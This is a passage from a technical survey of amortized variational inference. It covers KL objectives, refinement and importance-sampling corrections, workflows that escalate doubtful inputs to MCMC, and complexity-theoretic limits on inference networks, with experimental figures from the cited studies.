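Reverse KL performs much better, especially on the nonlinear tasks. The two-peak example suggests why. Swapping two hidden units of a neural network, along with their connections, leaves its predictions unchanged, so the posterior over the weights has many equivalent peaks. A draw from any peak predicts well, but a draw from between peaks may predict badly. Replacing the Gaussians with normalizing flows cut the forward KL network's error on one-input nonlinear regression from 49.7 to 16.1, but barely changed the reverse KL result.

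Good predictions don't show that the posterior is right. Mittal and colleagues also measured how far the networks' draws were from MCMC samples, using the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one set of points has to move to match the other. On nonlinear regression with 25 inputs, the distance was 36.3 for the forward KL, 35.9 for the reverse KL, and 36.5 for the prior. By this measure, neither network had learned much about the posterior, although the MCMC samples may have missed many of the peaks. For finding the centers of two clusters in five dimensions, the flow trained on the forward KL had a distance of 1.2, against 3.0 for the reverse KL, even though the reverse KL gave better predictions. For the mean of a two-dimensional Gaussian, where the family contains the posterior, both objectives came close to the exact answer.

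*In-Context Parametric Inference* (Mittal, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a companion study over 88 tasks, shows how much the scoring rule matters. It averaged the predictions of many draws before computing the error, which is how a Bayesian would normally predict. On linear regression with 100 inputs, the forward KL now did better, with an error of 25.5 against 28.5 for the reverse KL and 14.5 for the true posterior. On nonlinear regression with 25 inputs, the reverse KL still had a much lower error, 101.8 against 276.2. Training on an equal mix of the two KLs gave an error of 95.7 there and was the most successful way to learn a posterior across all the tasks. Overall, networks that returned a single best estimate predicted better than those that returned a posterior, but the scores didn't reward conveying uncertainty about the parameters, which a single estimate can't do.

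The first of the two studies also tested the choice of training inputs. The assumed model generated data with a small neural network, but the test data came from a Gaussian process, which produces a different kind of random curve. With independent Gaussians, the squared error was 14.7 for the forward KL and 0.155 for the reverse KL when both were trained on datasets simulated from the assumed model. Training the reverse KL network on datasets from the Gaussian process instead lowered its error to 0.066. The model and divergence were unchanged, so the improvement came from the inputs. The forward KL network couldn't be trained this way because the Gaussian process datasets don't come with true parameters for the assumed model.

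### Language models as posterior samplers

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, applied a GFlowNet objective to text. They treated a chain of reasoning as a latent variable z connecting a question to its answer. A language model can easily compute the joint probability of a question, a chain and an answer, but it can't directly sample chains that fit a known answer. They therefore trained a copy of the model to produce chains in proportion to that joint probability.

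In a preliminary test, a model with 6 billion parameters was asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100. The KL divergence from its output to a uniform distribution was 3.37 nats before training and about 0.0001 after. Reinforcement learning with PPO taught the model to give valid numbers but left the distribution heavily skewed, because a reward that is equal for all valid numbers does not favor an even spread.

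The main reasoning test was addition and subtraction with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. Training used 50 worked solutions and 1,000 further questions with answers, all with three or four numbers.

| Training method | Accuracy, 3 numbers | Accuracy, 4 numbers | Accuracy, 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
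| GFlowNet | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

The GFlowNet's advantage was largest on problems with four numbers. On problems with five, which were longer than any in the training set, it still solved about three times as many as supervised fine-tuning. Its advantage was less consistent when the model classified sentences from movie reviews as objective or subjective. With 20 labeled examples, the GFlowNet reached 81.1% accuracy and supervised fine-tuning 69.1%, but with 50 examples supervised fine-tuning was slightly ahead, 89.7% to 87.7%.

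In both tasks the trained model received only the question, because it has to predict the answer. Bayer and colleagues' conditioning gap can arise in this setup. The gap does little harm when each question has one correct answer, and Hu and colleagues use this setup only in such cases. When they trained a model to fill in a missing sentence of a story, they also gave it the story's ending.

Except for the random-number test, these results measure task performance rather than distance from the posterior. Zhao and colleagues' later measurements on a small story-writing model suggest that this distance can be large, even for a network trained on exact posterior samples. Hu and colleagues note that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge. If the language model assigns high probability to a false chain of reasoning, an accurate sampler will produce it often.

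Researchers are still developing both kinds of objective for language models. *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) proposes a family of losses that can use a model's own samples or samples from elsewhere. *Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) uses both directions of KL to train a model that reasons in continuous latent states instead of words. One network infers these states using the answer, and a second produces them without it. Each KL term updates one network while the other stays fixed, and averages over the fixed network's distribution. Both terms, including the one labeled "reverse", therefore push the network being trained to cover everything the other produces. If only the second network were trained, the first could rely on states that are impossible to guess without the answer.

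## Correcting the network's answer for each input

An inference network uses the same small amount of computation on every input. The analyst can use more on a particular input, either by improving the parameters of q or by correcting samples drawn from q. Improving the parameters reduces only the amortization gap, while correcting the samples can also reduce the approximation gap.

### Refining the answer with gradient steps

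The simplest method is per-instance optimization that starts from the network's output instead of an arbitrary point:

1. Run the network on x to get λ₀, the parameters of q.
2. Draw z from q and use the draw to estimate the gradient of the ELBO with respect to the parameters.
3. Move the parameters a small distance in that direction: λ_{k+1} = λ_k + α × gradient, where α is the step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K updates, and return the distribution with parameters λ_K.

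For the Gaussian posterior with a correlation of 0.8, the network that put one mean at 0.5 instead of 0 had an amortization gap of 0.35 nats. Updating the means with exact gradients and a step size of 0.1 reduces the gap to 0.11 nats after one step and 0.02 after five. Progress then slows because the ELBO is nearly flat along the length of the ellipse. Larger steps would help in that direction, but with a step size above 0.4 the search overshoots across the ellipse and diverges. The approximation gap stays at 0.51 nats regardless of the number of steps.

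### Refining during training

Refinement can also be part of training, so that the decoder learns from better posteriors. In *On the challenges of learning with inference networks on sparse, high-dimensional data*, Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman (2017) updated the decoder using the refined parameters, λ_K, and the encoder using the ordinary ELBO at the unrefined parameters, λ₀.

Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, objected that this trains the encoder for the wrong job, since it only has to supply a good starting point. They trained both networks on the ELBO at λ_K and differentiated through the refinement steps to reach the encoder. For a single step, the chain rule gives

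gradient at λ₀ = (I + αH) × gradient at λ₁,

where I is the identity matrix and H contains the second derivatives of the ELBO at λ₀. Computing H in full would take too long, so they approximated its product with the gradient by comparing gradients at two nearby points.

In the Gaussian example, each step halves an error across the ellipse but shrinks an error along it by only 6%. With five steps, differentiating through the refinement makes the encoder's training signal about 1,000 times weaker for errors across the ellipse, but less than twice as weak for errors along it. The encoder therefore learns mainly to avoid the errors that refinement leaves behind. But when Kim and colleagues didn't cap the size of the gradients, the model came to rely too heavily on refinement, and the encoder's own answers were poor.

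### Gains and running costs

Kim and colleagues first tested their method on a fixed, known model that generates sequences of five tokens from two latent variables. The average log-likelihood was about −19.63 nats. An ordinary encoder reached an ELBO of −21.77, and the semi-amortized version, with 20 refinement steps, reached −20.13. This reduced the inference gap from 2.14 to 0.50 nats. Twenty steps from a random starting point left a gap of 2.70 nats, which is larger than the ordinary encoder's gap without refinement.

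They then trained models on questions and answers from Yahoo. The table shows the average results per text. The methods that used refinement ran it for 20 steps.

| Method | Log-likelihood or ELBO (nats) | KL from q to the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with no latent variables | −329.1 | – |
| Ordinary VAE | −330.2 | 0.01 |
| Refinement, without differentiating through the steps | −330.5 | 7.80 |
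| Refinement, differentiating through the steps | −327.5 | 7.19 |

Both kinds of refinement prevented the posterior collapse seen in the ordinary VAE, but only the semi-amortized model beat the plain language model. Most of its gain came from learning a better decoder. When Kim and colleagues refined the ordinary VAE's posteriors at query time, using 40 steps from a random start, its perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, so lower is better) fell only from 62.7 to 62.3. The semi-amortized model reached 60.4. On OMNIGLOT characters the gains were small. The ELBO was −90.43 nats for the ordinary VAE, −90.19 with Krishnan and colleagues' method and −90.05 with the semi-amortized model.

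Refinement at query time mattered more in Krishnan and colleagues' experiments on word counts from news articles, which used 100 refinement steps. Perplexity was 384 without any refinement, 344 with refinement only at query time, and 331 with refinement during training as well. When they trained a model with refinement but skipped it at query time, perplexity was 376, so most of the benefit required extra computation for every article.

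Some inputs needed much more correction than others. The KL divergence between the encoder's answer and the refined one rose with the number of rare words in a document (rank correlation of about 0.88 on training data). A deeper encoder didn't solve the problem. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the encoder needs many passes through the data to learn what rare words imply, and that the decoder meanwhile learns from almost random signals.

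Each refinement step requires a forward and a backward pass through the decoder, which a plain inference network doesn't use to answer a query. With 50 steps, training took 1.5 days instead of 8 hours on a set of film ratings, and 3 days instead of 32.5 hours on a larger set from Netflix. Differentiating through the steps adds at least one more gradient calculation per step during training. Most of the benefit came from refining in the early epochs, so the analyst can save time by using fewer steps later.

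### Learning the updates

Plain gradient steps are inefficient when the ELBO is steep in one direction and flat in another. In the Gaussian example, multiplying the gradient by the true covariance matrix would reach the best means in a single step. The analyst doesn't know that matrix, but a network could learn a similar rule during training.

*Iterative Amortized Inference* (Marino, Yue and Mandt, 2018) uses an inference network that takes the approximate posterior's current parameters and the gradient of the ELBO, and outputs new parameters. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, and training adjusts the network so that its updates raise the ELBO. In another version, the network receives the errors used to compute the gradient, which measure how far the reconstruction is from x and how far z is from the prior mean. That version did better with few steps.

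On handwritten digits, the learned updates reached a better ELBO in fewer steps than conventional optimizers. They remained stable for hundreds of steps, although Marino and colleagues had trained the network with only 16. Compared with ordinary encoders, the method improved the estimated log-likelihood from −84.14 to −83.84 nats on digits and reduced perplexity from 323 to 285 on news articles. Because the decoders had the same architecture, Marino and colleagues attribute these gains to better inference. But each decoder learned its own weights, so the gains also include any improvement in the model. Each query still requires several passes through the decoder.

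### Reusing the intermediate steps

Refinement produces a series of distributions, q₀ to q_K, and ordinarily only the last one trains the decoder. In buffered stochastic variational inference, Shu and colleagues keep one draw from each distribution and its importance weight, and train the decoder on

log(π₀w₀ + π₁w₁ + … + π_K w_K),

where the π values are non-negative and add up to 1. The draws aren't independent, because each one influences the next update. But once the earlier draws are known, the next distribution is fixed, so its weight still averages to p(x). The weighted sum therefore averages to p(x) too, and by Jensen's inequality its expected logarithm is at most log p(x).

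The table shows estimates of log p(x) on test images, in nats. The buffered method used nine refinement steps, which give ten weights, and the other two methods used ten draws or ten steps.

| Images | Ordinary VAE | IWAE | Refinement | Buffered refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMNIGLOT characters | −89.83 | −89.02 | −89.65 | −88.80 |
| House numbers | −2202.90 | −2148.67 | −2074.43 | −2059.62 |
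| Clothing | −1733.86 | −1705.28 | −1710.15 | −1699.44 |

Buffering did better than ordinary refinement on all three datasets. On two of them, training on the IWAE bound without any refinement also beat ordinary refinement. Updating the decoder with all ten draws takes longer than using one, so Shu and colleagues also tried a version that uses a single draw, picked with probability proportional to its term in the sum. This version takes as long to train as ordinary refinement. On OMNIGLOT, it also did better on test images than the version that used every draw, which overfitted.

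### A second network that adjusts the encoder

Pollastro and colleagues avoid repeated steps. They freeze a trained encoder with weights φ₀ and add a second network, h, that reads x and outputs a change to those weights:

φ(x) = φ₀ + h(x).

The encoder then runs once with the adjusted weights. To stay small, h generates the weight changes one block at a time, using a learned code that identifies each block.

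In their test with a known model, this reduced the amortization gap by 1.47 nats. It also reduced the average distance from the approximate posterior's mean to the true posterior's peak from 1.44 to 0.56, in units of the posterior's spread. They found similar results when they repeated the experiment with ten base encoders and ten second networks for each. However, an ordinary encoder with the same total number of parameters beat the base encoder by 0.99 nats, so about two thirds of the gain could have come from the extra parameters alone. Pollastro and colleagues didn't report the ELBO of the best Gaussian for each observation, so the size of the remaining amortization gap is unknown.

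Pollastro and colleagues also prove that their variational family contains the standard one, and conclude that the best possible ELBO can't be worse. The proof sets the output of h to zero for every x, which restores the original encoder. The proof is correct, but a wider encoder has the same property, because its extra units can have weights of zero. As they acknowledge, the proof doesn't guarantee an improvement after training. Their "family" is the set of answers an encoder can give across all inputs. The answer for any one observation is still a Gaussian with independent coordinates, so the approximation gap is unchanged for a fixed decoder.

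*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022) defines a semi-amortized model as one that has access to the objective when it answers a query. By that definition, the instance-adaptive encoder is fully amortized because it never evaluates the ELBO for a new x. If h produces a bad adjustment for an unfamiliar input, the error therefore goes uncorrected.

### Correcting the samples

Importance sampling does not change the network's parameters. The analyst draws many values of z from q and averages them using their importance weights, w. As the number of draws grows, these weighted averages converge to the averages under the posterior, provided that q gives some probability to every value the posterior allows. The result isn't limited to the variational family, so both the amortization gap and the variational gap can disappear.

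The price depends on how uneven the weights are. A common measure is the sample efficiency,

(Σw)² / (n Σw²),

for n draws. It equals 1 when all the weights are the same. The clinic's doctor, who puts the chance of illness at 30%, has an efficiency of 91%, so 1,000 weighted draws are worth about 910 exact ones. Small errors multiply in high dimensions: with 50 independent coordinates and an efficiency of 90% for each, the overall efficiency is 0.5%.

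*Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference* (Dax et al., 2022) used this method to correct networks that infer the properties of astronomical events from gravitational waves. The weights also gave an unbiased estimate of p(x), and a low efficiency flagged cases where the network had failed.

*Simulation-based Inference for Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron Stars* (2026) reports a correction for the simulated event with the worst error in the inferred masses. Before the correction, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from a reference posterior was 0.355 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit. Reweighting a million draws reduced it to 0.0105 bits. The efficiency was only 0.2%, so the million draws were equivalent to about 2,000 exact ones. Generating the million draws took 80 seconds and computing their weights took about 12 CPU hours, which was still faster than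 a standard analysis.

If the efficiency is too low, the analyst can improve q before reweighting. *Tuning neural posterior estimation for gravitational wave inference* (Kolmus, Janquart et al., 2024) refined the network's predictions for individual events and raised the average efficiency from nearly 0% to between 10% and 80% within ten minutes.

Another option is to start MCMC chains from the network's draws. Each step moves z in a way that preserves the true posterior, so with enough steps the starting point no longer matters. A good starting point shortens the early part of the run that the analyst discards.

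### Sending only doubtful inputs to slower methods

Most inputs may not need any correction. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, combine these methods in three stages for scientists with thousands of datasets to analyze:

1. The network draws 2,000 posterior samples. A quick test compares the dataset's summary statistics with those of the training data. If they are farther from the average than 95% of the training datasets are, the dataset goes to stage 2. Otherwise the analyst accepts the samples.
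2. Importance sampling reweights the draws, after smoothing the largest weights to make the result more stable. If a reliability score for the weights is too high, the dataset goes to stage 3.
3. An MCMC method runs 2,048 short chains in parallel, starting from the network's draws. If the chains don't agree with each other, the analyst runs them for longer or reconsiders the model.

Li and colleagues tested the workflow on four problems: fitting a distribution of extreme values, a regression with yes-or-no outcomes, experiments on perception in mice, and a model of how people make quick decisions. The table shows how many datasets each stage accepted. The times include training the network, and the last column gives the estimated time to run MCMC on every dataset.

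| Problem | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Unresolved | Workflow (minutes) | MCMC only (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 | 15 | 85 |
| Yes-or-no regression | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 | 5 | 688 |
| Mouse perception | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 | 37 | 2,217 |
| Human decisions | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 | 659 | 11,594 |

The savings were smallest in the extreme-value problem, partly because stage 1 rejected almost half the datasets. Li and colleagues had deliberately drawn the test data from a wider prior than the training data. In the regression problem, test and training data came from the same source, and stage 1 flagged 4.8% of datasets, about the false alarm rate expected from a 95% threshold. The rejected samples in that problem were generally good.

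Starting the chains from the network's draws sometimes helped even when those draws had failed both earlier checks. In tests on 20 such datasets per problem, chains started this way converged sooner than chains started from random points on the extreme-value and human-decision problems, but not on the other two.

A simple calculation shows what limits the savings. Suppose the network answers a query in 0.01 seconds, MCMC takes 4 seconds, and the system escalates 5% of queries directly to MCMC. The average time per query is

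0.01 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.21 seconds,

which is 19 times faster than using MCMC for everything. Even an infinitely fast network couldn't make the system more than 20 times faster, because the escalated queries take up almost all the time. Now add importance sampling as a middle stage that takes 0.05 seconds and resolves 88% of the escalated queries, about the share in the regression problem. The average falls to

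0.01 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.12 × 4 = 0.0365 seconds,

or about 110 times faster than MCMC alone.

Which 5% of queries the system escalates affects its accuracy but not the amount of computation. If the network is badly wrong on 2% of queries and the test flags all of them, the slower methods can correct every one. If the flags are unrelated to the network's errors, 1.9% of all queries still get a bad answer. The stage 1 test falls between these two cases. It measures how unusual a dataset is, not how wrong the posterior is, and Li and colleagues found that some ordinary-looking datasets had poor posteriors. For high-stakes uses, they suggest using importance sampling on every dataset. In the regression problem, this would take about 8 minutes for all 10,000 datasets at the speed they recorded, plus the time for any further MCMC runs.

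### When correction fails

None of these methods reliably finds a peak that the network has missed. In the earlier example, the posterior has equal peaks at −5 and 5, and the network returns only one of them. The gradient of the ELBO is practically zero there, so refinement leaves q where it is. The sample efficiency is close to 100%, because the importance weights are almost all equal. A Markov chain that takes small steps could run for a very long time without reaching the other peak, because it has to cross a region where the density is over 100,000 times lower than at the peaks. The risk is smaller for networks trained on the forward KL, such as Li and colleagues', because that objective favors approximations that cover every peak.

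Refinement, reweighting and ordinary MCMC need a joint density, p(z,x), that the analyst can evaluate. If a simulator has no usable likelihood, a scientist can train a network on the simulator's output but can't use these methods to correct the network's answers. Gradient refinement also requires an ELBO that is differentiable with respect to the parameters of q.

Even a perfect correction only recovers the posterior of the model the analyst has written down. If an input looks unusual because that model is wrong, as when real measurements contain a kind of noise that the simulator leaves out, the slower methods will accurately compute the posterior of the wrong model.

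## Computational hardness and the limits of amortization

Larger networks, richer variational families and extra refinement steps reduce the error of amortized inference. They probably can't remove it for every model and input, because inference that accurate would solve problems that most computer scientists believe can't be solved quickly.

### Inference can encode logic puzzles

A belief network, or Bayesian network, is a set of variables, each with a table of probabilities that depends on a few of the others. In 1990, Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP. "Quickly" and "fast" here mean in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power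 of the problem's size.

The proof works because belief networks can encode satisfiability problems (Huggins, 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*). A satisfiability problem consists of a list of clauses, such as "a or not b or c", and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause hold. In the corresponding belief network, a fair coin flip sets each of the n variables, each clause has its own variable that records whether it holds, and a final variable is true if every clause holds. The probability that the final variable is true is the number of solutions divided by 2^n, so computing it exactly reveals whether a solution exists.

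Ten thousand simulations would usually estimate that probability to within 0.01, although they couldn't distinguish zero from 2^−100. But simulation becomes slow once there is an observation to match. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a conditional probability to within a fixed error below 0.5 is also NP-hard. (Always answering 50% is never off by more than 0.5.) Huggins adds that randomized algorithms don't help unless they can solve every problem in NP, which few theorists believe they can. Getting within a fixed percentage of the true probability is as hard as counting the solutions. Dagum and Luby note in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997) that approximation is NP-hard even with a single observed variable.

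### One model and unlimited training

In these theorems, each satisfiability problem gets its own belief network. Amortization usually deals with one fixed model, and a developer could spend years of computation on it before the first query.

Kautz and Selman (1996), in *Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation*, studied the same idea in logic. They translated a set of logical statements into a simpler form that allows fast answers, which spreads the work of translation over all later queries. Finding the best such translation is also intractable. This leaves open whether a compact form exists that could be found with unlimited time.

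For inference, a single model that contains every satisfiability problem of a given size makes this very unlikely. The model has three parts:

1. There are n fair random bits, the latent variables z.
2. Every possible three-variable clause has a switch, which is on or off with equal probability. For 20 variables there are 9,120 switches.
3. An independent event R occurs with probability 2^(−2n).

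The observation x consists of the switch positions and the fact that either every switched-on clause holds or R occurred. The network has to return the probability of R. If the switched-on clauses have k solutions, Bayes' rule gives

P(R|x) = 2^(−2n) / [2^(−2n) + (1 − 2^(−2n)) × k/2^n].

If there are no solutions, R must have occurred, so its posterior probability is 1. If there is at least one solution, the denominator is at least 2^(−n), so the posterior probability of R is at most 2^(−n). With three variables and all eight clauses on, this probability is 100%. Turning off any one clause creates a solution and lowers it to 11%. With 20 variables, changing one switch can lower it from 100% to less than one in a million.

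For three or more variables, a network with an error below 0.4 would output a value above 0.6 when there is no solution and below 0.6 when there is one, so it would decide satisfiability. If, for every n, a polynomial-size network could do this, then by a theorem that Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level. This hierarchy is an endless series of problem classes, starting with P (the problems that computers can solve in polynomial time) and NP, and most theorists believe the classes keep getting harder.

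The argument depends only on the size of the finished network, so it applies no matter how much data and computation went into training. The whole error is amortization gap, as it was with the doctor's estimate at the clinic.

However, the argument shows only that a network must be wrong on some inputs, and simulations from this model almost never produce those inputs. With 20 variables, any setting of the bits violates 1,140 of the possible clauses, so it is a solution only if all 1,140 of their switches are off. The probability of that is 2^−1140, compared with 2^−40 for R, so when the observed event occurs, R is practically always the reason. A network that output 100% whatever the switches would pass any realistic test on simulated data, but it would be completely wrong whenever a user entered clauses that have a solution.

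### When most inputs are hard

In other models, inference fails on almost every simulated input. Suppose z is a string of random bits and x = f(z), where f is a one-way function, meaning that f is easy to compute but no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces a given output. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. The posterior puts all its probability on values of z that f maps to x, so drawing a single posterior sample would invert f.

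More training data doesn't help. A scientist can quickly simulate pairs of z and x, but a codebreaker can too, and a one-way function is by definition secure against any polynomial-time attack that uses such pairs, including training a network on them.

If every z gives a different x, the posterior puts all its probability on one value. Suppose the network's draws equal that value with an average probability of δ. By Jensen's inequality, its average forward KL is then at least log(1/δ), which is 20.7 nats if δ is one in a billion. The analyst could detect the failure immediately, either with Domke's check or by applying f to the network's answer and comparing the result with x, but would have no fast way to correct the answers.

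### Diffusion models as priors

The same difficulty can arise with diffusion models, which people use to fill in missing parts of photographs or reconstruct medical scans. Here z is the complete image, the diffusion model supplies the prior, and x consists of m noisy measurements of z. Gupta, Jalal and colleagues proved in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) that, if one-way functions exist, a diffusion model can sample quickly from some priors whose posteriors take more than polynomial time to sample.

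The construction starts with a prior over pairs (s, f(s)), and the measurements reveal only f(s). One can sample from the prior by picking s and computing f(s), but sampling from the posterior requires inverting f.

The hard part was showing that a diffusion model can represent such a prior. The model must describe the distribution at every level of added noise, and at intermediate levels many of the pairs blur together. Gupta and colleagues therefore encoded each bit of f(s) as a number drawn from a Gaussian restricted to evenly spaced values, where the bit determines whether the values shift by half a step. Moderate noise hides the shift and leaves a simple distribution. With less noise, a network can recover s by rounding. A network of polynomial size can therefore represent the distribution at every noise level.

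The theorem covers all algorithms, including sequential Monte Carlo with any polynomial number of particles. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, posterior sampling can take time exponential in m. Rejection sampling is then close to the fastest possible method in general.

Later work has found related barriers. *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions* (2025) reports that, for some distributions, one polynomial-time denoiser can match another's training objective almost exactly and still produce bad samples. *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (2025) shows that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, even learning the denoiser for a general mixture of Gaussians takes more than polynomial time.

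Risteski and Vuong (2026), in *A computational phase transition for learning-to-sample from Ising models*, showed that even exact samples may not be enough to train a sampler. An Ising model is a distribution over variables that are each +1 or −1, with a matrix J of interaction strengths between pairs. If the largest and smallest eigenvalues of J differ by less than 1, efficient algorithms can learn to sample from the model. They proved that for any limit above 1 on this difference, there are models within the limit that no efficient algorithm can learn to sample from, even given the model's exact parameters and polynomially many samples.

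In their hard models, likely configurations encode messages with valid digital signatures. The training samples contain such signed messages, but producing a new one would require forging a signature. An efficient learner therefore either repeats its training data, up to a simple transformation, or produces configurations that the model almost never generates. If a posterior has this form, training a network on exact posterior samples won't teach it to produce new ones.

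### What the arguments assume

All these limits on speed rest on unproved assumptions. If P equaled NP, satisfiability would have a fast algorithm and one-way functions wouldn't exist, so none of these arguments would show that inference is slow. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported on December 3, 2026 that P versus NP was still open and that researchers generally think the two classes differ.

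These results rest on unproven assumptions stronger than P ≠ NP. The fixed-model argument requires that satisfiability have no polynomial-size circuits. The results on typical inputs require one-way functions or specific cryptographic assumptions, because NP problems could be hard in the worst case and still be easy on most inputs.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved a related conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, within hours of each other. It concerns the permanent of an n × n matrix, which is calculated by multiplying the entries for each way of pairing rows with columns and adding the products. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that computing the permanent with only additions, multiplications and constants takes more than polynomially many operations.

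Some inference problems require exactly this sum. Suppose a radar screen shows n dots from n aircraft, and z specifies which dot belongs to which aircraft. If all pairings are equally likely beforehand, the marginal likelihood is a permanent divided by the number of pairings. But the theorem does not rule out good approximations. Mark Jerrum, Alistair Sinclair and Eric Vigoda had already found a randomized polynomial-time method that approximates the permanent of any matrix without negative entries. Neural networks can also compare numbers, which the circuits in the theorem can't.

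### Structure that makes inference easier

Real problems may be much easier than ones built from cryptographic functions. *Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) emphasizes that exact inference is limited by treewidth rather than the number of variables. Treewidth is roughly how many variables the calculation has to consider jointly. A chain of 1,000 yes-or-no variables has a treewidth of 1, so a sum with 2^1000 terms takes only a few thousand operations. A 20 × 20 grid has a treewidth of 20 and needs about 400 million operations. A 100 × 100 grid is too large for exact methods of this kind.

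Low treewidth is a strong requirement. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) cites a result that random graphs with enough connections almost always have treewidth proportional to their size. In *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*, Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha (2012) asked whether some other pattern of connections could guarantee fast inference, and proved that none can for planar graphs (those that can be drawn without crossing lines), assuming that satisfiability has no polynomial-size circuits. As in the fixed-model argument, an algorithm can prepare for a graph in advance, and only the numbers attached to the graph vary.

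Restricting those numbers can also make inference tractable. Huggins describes an algorithm by Dagum and Luby that works when the conditional probabilities aren't extreme. For each value of a variable, the analyst divides its highest conditional probability by its lowest, and the largest of these ratios must not grow too fast with network size. At the clinic the largest ratio is 18, because a positive test has a probability of 90% for ill patients and 5% for healthy ones. The satisfiability model doesn't meet this condition, because its clauses hold or fail with certainty.

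However, many mildly informative observations can together have the same effect as an extreme one. Importance weights for draws from the prior contain one factor for each observation, so with ten such tests the weights could differ by a factor of 18^10, or about 3.6 trillion.

Gupta and colleagues point out that people run approximate posterior samplers for images every day and that the results seem decent. Xun, Gupta and Price (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, which gives a polynomial-time algorithm for log-concave priors. A prior is log-concave if its log density curves downward everywhere, as a Gaussian's does. The prior needs this property only locally if a rough first estimate of z is available, which older reconstruction methods can supply in medical imaging. Under their assumptions, the algorithm's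 error is at most twice the smallest error any method could achieve.

A rough estimate also makes a simplified version of the cryptographic example easy to solve, because any point close enough to (s, f(s)) reveals s. Xun and colleagues conclude that the hardness may lie only in finding the right region. An inference network could supply a useful starting point only if it picks that region.

Another response is to accept a weaker guarantee than sampling from the true posterior. *Efficient Approximate Posterior Sampling with Annealed Langevin Monte Carlo* (Parulekar, Rout and colleagues, 2025) gives a polynomial-time algorithm whose samples are close in KL divergence to the posterior for a slightly noisier prior, and close in Fisher divergence to the true posterior. Fisher divergence compares the slopes of the two log densities, so it is sensitive to the shape of each peak but barely to how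 much probability separate peaks hold. This may be enough for producing a realistic image, but not for estimating the probability that a scan shows a tumor.

### More computation for hard queries

The hardness results apply to MCMC and per-instance optimization as well as to inference networks, so they don't show that any one approach is better on every problem. But unlike an inference network, a slow method can run for a day on one difficult query. For a satisfiability problem with 20 variables, a computer can try all 1,048,576 settings.

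Kautz and Selman built such a fallback into their system. It keeps two simplified versions of the original statements, one logically stronger and one weaker. If the weaker version implies the query, the answer is yes. If even the stronger version doesn't imply it, the answer is no. In the remaining cases, the system can answer "don't know" or run the slow method on the original statements. It never gives a wrong answer, whereas an inference network has no comparable check for which of its answers are reliable.

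Refining a network's answer for each input follows the same principle but lacks the guarantee. The Scientist AI proposal in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also allows for extra computation at run time to improve the network's predictions. A little extra computation may be enough for ordinary statistical models. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, Ko and Domke (2026) trained a single network that accepts descriptions of many different models. It was competitive with MCMC and per-instance variational inference while using much less computation per query, and importance sampling could improve its accuracy further.

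### Common and rare queries

Like the earlier linear encoder, a network of limited capacity tends to be least accurate on queries that were rare in training. Suppose a network is too small to take account of how common a disease is. It was trained on positive tests, 99% from the original clinic, where 1% of patients are ill, and 1% from a specialist clinic, where half are. The correct probability that a patient who tests positive is ill is 15.4% at the original clinic and 94.7% at the specialist clinic.

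Minimizing the average reverse KL makes the network output 16.0% for everyone. Its error is 0.00014 nats at the original clinic but 2.04 nats at the specialist clinic. The average error is 0.02 nats, which looks excellent. If the two clinics supplied equal numbers of tests, the network would output 64% instead and be badly wrong at both.

Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020) proposed in *A Theory of Learning to Infer* that the brain has an inference network of limited capacity, which becomes more accurate on common queries than on rare ones. Some experiments had found that people give too little weight to prior probabilities, and others that they give too little weight to new evidence. According to the theory, which error people make depends on the questions they are used to. In an experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues controlled which error participants made by changing the mix of questions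 they encountered.

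## Whether the gap can be bounded for a deployed system

People who rely on an inference network want a bound on the error of each answer, not just a low average error. An analyst can estimate the average error on simulated data quite well, but bounding the error on a single real input is much harder. A guarantee about the average can also fail when the distribution of inputs changes.

The quantity to bound is the whole inference gap, not just the amortization gap.

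### From nats to probabilities

Most users want a probability, such as the chance that a patient is ill. Pinsker's inequality converts a KL divergence into a limit on the error in such a probability. For any event A,

|q(A) − p(A)| ≤ √(KL/2),

where KL can be the reverse or the forward KL. The doctor who puts the chance of illness at 30% has a reverse KL of 0.0676 nats, so the inequality limits the error to 0.18. The actual error is 0.15.

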